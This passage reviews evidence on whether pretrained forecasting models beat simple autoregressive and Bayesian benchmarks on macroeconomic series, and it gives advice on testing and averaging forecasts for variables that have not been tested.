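Further training on economic data does not reliably improve pretrained forecasting models. Carriero and colleagues report that, in a study by Guerron-Quintana and others, further training on a short macroeconomic sample made Chronos-2 worse for most combinations of variable and forecast horizon. They add that the same study found Chronos-2 beat a Bayesian vector autoregression on average, mostly in crises. Ebrahim and colleagues, by contrast, found that an ARIMA model fitted to each series was more accurate on average than TimesFM-3 on 2025–26 data. Pretrained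 models can produce sensible forecasts for series they have never seen, but on most macroeconomic targets they have not been clearly better than a simple model fitted to the target.

### What to expect for an untested variable

A model's good record on GDP is only weak evidence that it will do well on another variable, such as exports. Its results for variables similar to the new one are a better guide. With Siliverstovs and Wochner's factor model, for example, a forecaster could reasonably expect gains on a new employment series and losses on a new exchange rate.

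The spread of results across series matters as much as the typical result. MACROCAST beat the AR(1) on about 86% of the 123 series one month ahead and about 75% at 12 months. The Bayesian vector autoregression beat it on 53% and 17%. Only about 1% of series had a ratio above 1.10 for MACROCAST one month ahead, while about a quarter did for the Bayesian model and the factor model at 12 months. A forecaster who applies MACROCAST to a similar new series therefore takes a much smaller risk than with the other two models, although its typical gain is tiny.

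Researchers usually don't have to rely on such inferences, because most untested variables have a history. At a minimum, they should run a rolling test on the variable itself and compare the results with those of an autoregression on the same dates, using data vintages if agencies revise the series. They should report at least two separate periods, including one with the kind of change that matters for that variable, such as a rapid rise for inflation or a tightening cycle for interest rates. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a review, similarly suggests that when the history is short, researchers compare an autoregression, a Bayesian vector autoregression and a pretrained model, and check whether the pretraining transfers to the application.

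Such a test can confirm a large gain but seldom a small one. Suppose the errors of the model and the benchmark are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.9, and the forecasts don't overlap. If the model's true relative RMSFE is 0.80, about 23 forecasts are enough for the average difference in squared errors to reach twice its standard error. If it is 0.95, that takes about 300 forecasts, or 75 years of quarterly data. Many of the gains in this literature are 5% or less. To confirm gains that small, the forecaster also needs results from many similar series, and series that move together provide partly the same evidence.

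If the variable has too little history for any test, averaging the model's forecast with the autoregression's limits the loss of accuracy if the model is worse and keeps most of the gain if it is better. With the same correlation of 0.9 and a model RMSFE 10% higher than the autoregression's, the average is only about 2% worse than the autoregression. If the model turns out to be 10% better, the average is still about 7% better.
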